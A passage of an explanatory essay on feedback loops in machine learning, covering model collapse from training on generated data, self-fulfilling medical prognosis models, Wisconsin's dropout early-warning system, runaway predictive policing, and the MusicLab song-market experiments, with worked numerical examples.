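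Another remedy is to keep every earlier training set and add new outputs to it. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that small language models and image generators deteriorated when each round's outputs replaced the old data, but not when the outputs were added to it. Accumulation works for the same reason as a gain of 1/n. Suppose a model learns one average from batches of equal size, and each batch's average has variance v. Replacement adds v to the error in every round, without limit. With accumulation, the nth batch has a weight of 1/n and adds v/n², so the total, v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), never exceeds 1.65v. Accumulation stops the model from drifting much further but, unlike an anchor, doesn't pull it back to the truth.

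### Filtering by users whose tastes change

Developers can also filter a model's outputs before training on them. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found in 2024 that even an imperfect checker could prevent collapse by discarding wrong answers. Filtering helps most with tasks such as arithmetic, where the checker's standard doesn't depend on the model.

When people choose the outputs they like, their preferences may change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies a loop in which a model's outputs shape users' preferences, those preferences decide which outputs survive, and the next model trains on the survivors. This can create a selection problem like the lender's. Suppose half of all human text is formal and half is casual, and a share p of the model's output is formal. Users come to like what they see, so they keep formal text e^(p − 0.5) times as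 often as casual text, which is only about 10 per cent more often when 60 per cent of outputs are formal.

With no human text in the training data, this small bias makes the model entirely formal if it starts more than half formal, and entirely casual if it starts less than half formal. If a tenth of the training data is human text, there are still two stable outcomes, at about 15 and 85 per cent formal. With a fifth or more, the only fixed point is half formal. The outside data needed to preserve variety may therefore be too little to prevent the system from settling into one of two self-reinforcing styles.

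*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) shows that when models train on one another's outputs, the effect of filtering for better outputs can be amplified, weakened or reversed. A developer that tests its filter on a single model could miss this.

The anchor also has to stay independent of the models. Web text that a developer collects today includes the output of earlier models, so a dataset labelled 20 per cent "human" may contain much less human text than that. The experiments on collapse avoid this problem because the researchers know which data are real.

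### Accurate predictions that harm patients

When a model predicts that a patient will do badly, doctors sometimes withhold a scarce or burdensome treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that using a model this way can harm patients while its measured accuracy stays the same or improves.

Their main example concerns radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The following numbers are invented. Half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 per cent of them survive six months with or without treatment. The other half have fast-growing tumours, which respond better to radiotherapy, so 40 per cent survive with treatment and 20 per cent without. The hospital has always treated everyone. It now adopts a model that correctly predicts survival of 60 and 40 per cent for the two groups,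 and treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50 per cent.

Overall survival falls from 50 to 40 per cent because the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it helped. Hospitals often judge a model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

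A higher AUC doesn't always mean that a model has done harm. If the hospital had previously treated nobody and the model led it to treat the patients with good prospects, a higher AUC would mean that those patients had benefited. A beneficial model can also lower the AUC, for example if it directs an effective treatment to high-risk patients, who then do better than predicted. Withdrawing the model because its AUC had fallen would harm those patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the AUC of some harmful models in their simulations rose by more than 0.1, without extreme treatment effects.

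Calibration is more informative at first, because the model still predicts 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours when only 20 per cent now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if deploying it changes nobody's chances. But the usual response to poor calibration is to update the model. The updated model predicts 20 per cent and is perfectly calibrated, yet these patients still go without treatment. Like the lender's forecast of 0.9, the new prediction is accurate but bad for the people concerned.

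They used no patient data, and their theorems cover a single deployment without retraining. The same invented hospital would have two stable outcomes under a slightly different rule, treating only patients whose predicted survival is above 30 per cent. If it treats fast-growing tumours, 40 per cent of those patients survive, so it goes on treating them. If it doesn't, 20 per cent survive, so it goes on withholding treatment. These outcomes would no longer be permanent if the hospital retrained repeatedly, each time on its latest 20 patients with such tumours. While it was treating them, each retraining would have a 25 per cent chance of ending treatment because six or fewer had survived. While it was withholding treatment, each retraining would have only a 9 per cent chance of restarting it because seven or more had survived. In the long run, the hospital would withhold a useful treatment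 about three quarters of the time.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar trap, also hypothetical. A hospital denies ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted survival is below 10 per cent. If this rule excludes patients who have had a stem-cell transplant, their survival may get worse, which would seem to justify the rule. Better machines might later make ECMO worthwhile for these patients, but the hospital would have no data to show this.

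*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced, as one remedy. Hospitals could also learn from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. These patients provide the missing evidence about treatment, although doctors may have chosen them for reasons not in the records. To measure whether a model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to it and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

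### A school warning system with an uncertain effect

Wisconsin retrained its Dropout Early Warning System partly on students the system had already scored. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the system ran from 2012 to 2023 and predicted each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time. Each year the state trained new models on the five most recent groups of students whose outcomes it knew. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21, for example, used students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Scores exist from 2013–14 onwards, so at least three of these five groups had already received predictions.

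The feedback here should be self-defeating, because a high-risk label is meant to bring a student extra help and so make the prediction less likely to come true. Farina and Perdomo cite these data as showing a jump in graduation at the cutoff, but the result in the original study is less certain. That study, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023), compared students whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff. These students are very similar apart from their labels, so a difference in their graduation rates should reflect the label.

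Moving from the moderate to the high-risk category raised the chance of graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. Moving from low to moderate risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. Both intervals include zero. The comparison can use only students very close to a cutoff, which left 1,888 students for the first estimate and 2,746 for the second.

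Even if the larger estimate, five points, were exactly right and applied to every high-risk student, the state's graduation rate would rise by only about half a point, because about 11 per cent of students received the high-risk label. A five-point effect also cannot explain why the system's scores were so pessimistic. Among students who graduated 80 per cent of the time, White students had scores of around 0.35 and other students around 0.6, or about 45 and 20 points too low.

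Self-defeating feedback of this kind cannot produce two stable forecasts, but it might produce a cycle, as it did for the hospital whose forecasts alternated between 90 and 20 per cent. Outcomes take about five years to reach the training data, so a full cycle would last at least ten years, nearly as long as the system existed. Training on five groups at once would make the cycle even harder to detect.

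Perdomo and colleagues found that the predictions ranked students well. About 97 per cent of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70 per cent of high-risk students. They attribute much of this gap to differences between schools and districts. Five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. When outcomes depend mostly on conditions that a forecast doesn't change, their sensitivity to the forecast is low, so any self-fulfilling loop is weak.

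### Patrols that record the crime they find

Predictive policing software sends officers to areas with many recorded crimes, and officers record crimes where they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn in which each ball is a recorded crime, coloured by which of two areas it occurred in. Each day an officer visits an area with probability equal to its share of the balls, and adds a ball of that area's colour after discovering a crime. In the model, patrols affect which crimes the police observe but not the true crime rates.

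If the two areas have equal crime rates, every division of patrols sustains itself, because an area that gets 70 per cent of patrols produces 70 per cent of the records on average. Early luck then determines the long-run division. If the urn starts with one recorded crime from each area, all long-run divisions are equally likely, so half the time one area ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols. If it starts with 100 from each, the final share is typically within a few percentage points of one half.

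If the rates differ at all, as in Ensign and colleagues' example of 10 and 11 per cent, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol. This is correct as a limit but has little bearing on any real police force. Under the mean dynamics, records in the 11 per cent area grow like the records in the 10 per cent area raised to the power 1.1. Moving patrols from an equal split to 90 per cent in the 11 per cent area would require the other area's records to grow about 3.5 billion-fold. With a difference this small, luck in the early records would matter far more than the limit.

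Larger differences between areas and shorter memories speed up convergence. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in Oakland, California, using police records for the starting balls and estimated drug use for the true crime rates. Each record had a 1 per cent chance of being dropped each day. One area should have received 57 per cent of patrols when paired with the area that had the next most records, and 61 per cent when paired with a randomly chosen area. In both cases, patrols converged almost entirely on that area in 1,000 runs of 1,000 simulated days.

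Crimes that residents report limit the feedback, because they enter the records wherever officers are. When reports and discoveries have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the area a long-run share of about 60 per cent instead of 57 in the first pairing, and 66 instead of 61 in the second. The runaway outcome disappears, but a modest error remains. This assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate. If people in one area distrust the police and rarely call them, the reports pull patrols towards the wrong division.

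Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that leaves the software unchanged. If officers spend 90 per cent of their days in one area, the police discard 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there and 10 per cent of those they discover in the other. The remaining crimes are proportional to the true rates. In simulations of PredPol, a widely used program, the uncorrected predictions varied greatly from run to run, while the corrected ones fluctuated around the right division. The correction needs some patrols in both areas, because it can't restore crimes that nobody observed.

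These patrols were simulated, as were the pricing algorithms that learned to collude. A field experiment in Los Angeles by P. Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler (2018) compared days on which officers followed an algorithm's predictions with days on which they followed an analyst's. The shares of arrests by racial and ethnic group did not differ significantly. Two of these researchers had helped found PredPol. The experiment is evidence against a large immediate bias, but it didn't test whether patrol data distort later predictions over many rounds. The algorithm also forecast burglaries and car thefts, which victims usually report themselves, so its feedback loop was probably weaker than one based on drug arrests.

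### The same songs in eight markets

Researchers need several copies of the same population, all following the same rule, to show that chance selects among persistent outcomes. A bank has only one credit market and a video service has only one audience, so researchers see a single history and cannot tell from it what else might have happened.

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) created such copies in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The site randomly assigned some visitors to a group that saw no information about popularity, and the others to one of eight separate markets that each displayed their own download counts. All eight markets started with counts of zero.

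Different songs became hits in different markets. One song that ranked 26th without popularity information came first in one market and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish at almost any rank. Outcomes varied more between markets when the site also listed the songs in order of downloads, as a simple recommender would.

In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008) swapped the download counts so the least popular songs appeared the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs gradually recovered, and people downloaded fewer songs overall than when the counts were true.

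These experiments closed the feedback loop, since each visitor's choices changed what later visitors saw. Chance produced clearly different outcomes from identical starts. Download counts accumulated, so early downloads mattered most, just as early data matter most for a lender that learns with a shrinking gain. It is less clear whether the differences between markets would have lasted. The experiments ended after a limited number of visitors, and the recovery of the best songs suggests that some differences would have faded. The site ranked songs by a simple count, and a recommender that learns each user's tastes and sometimes shows unpopular items could make early luck matter more or less.
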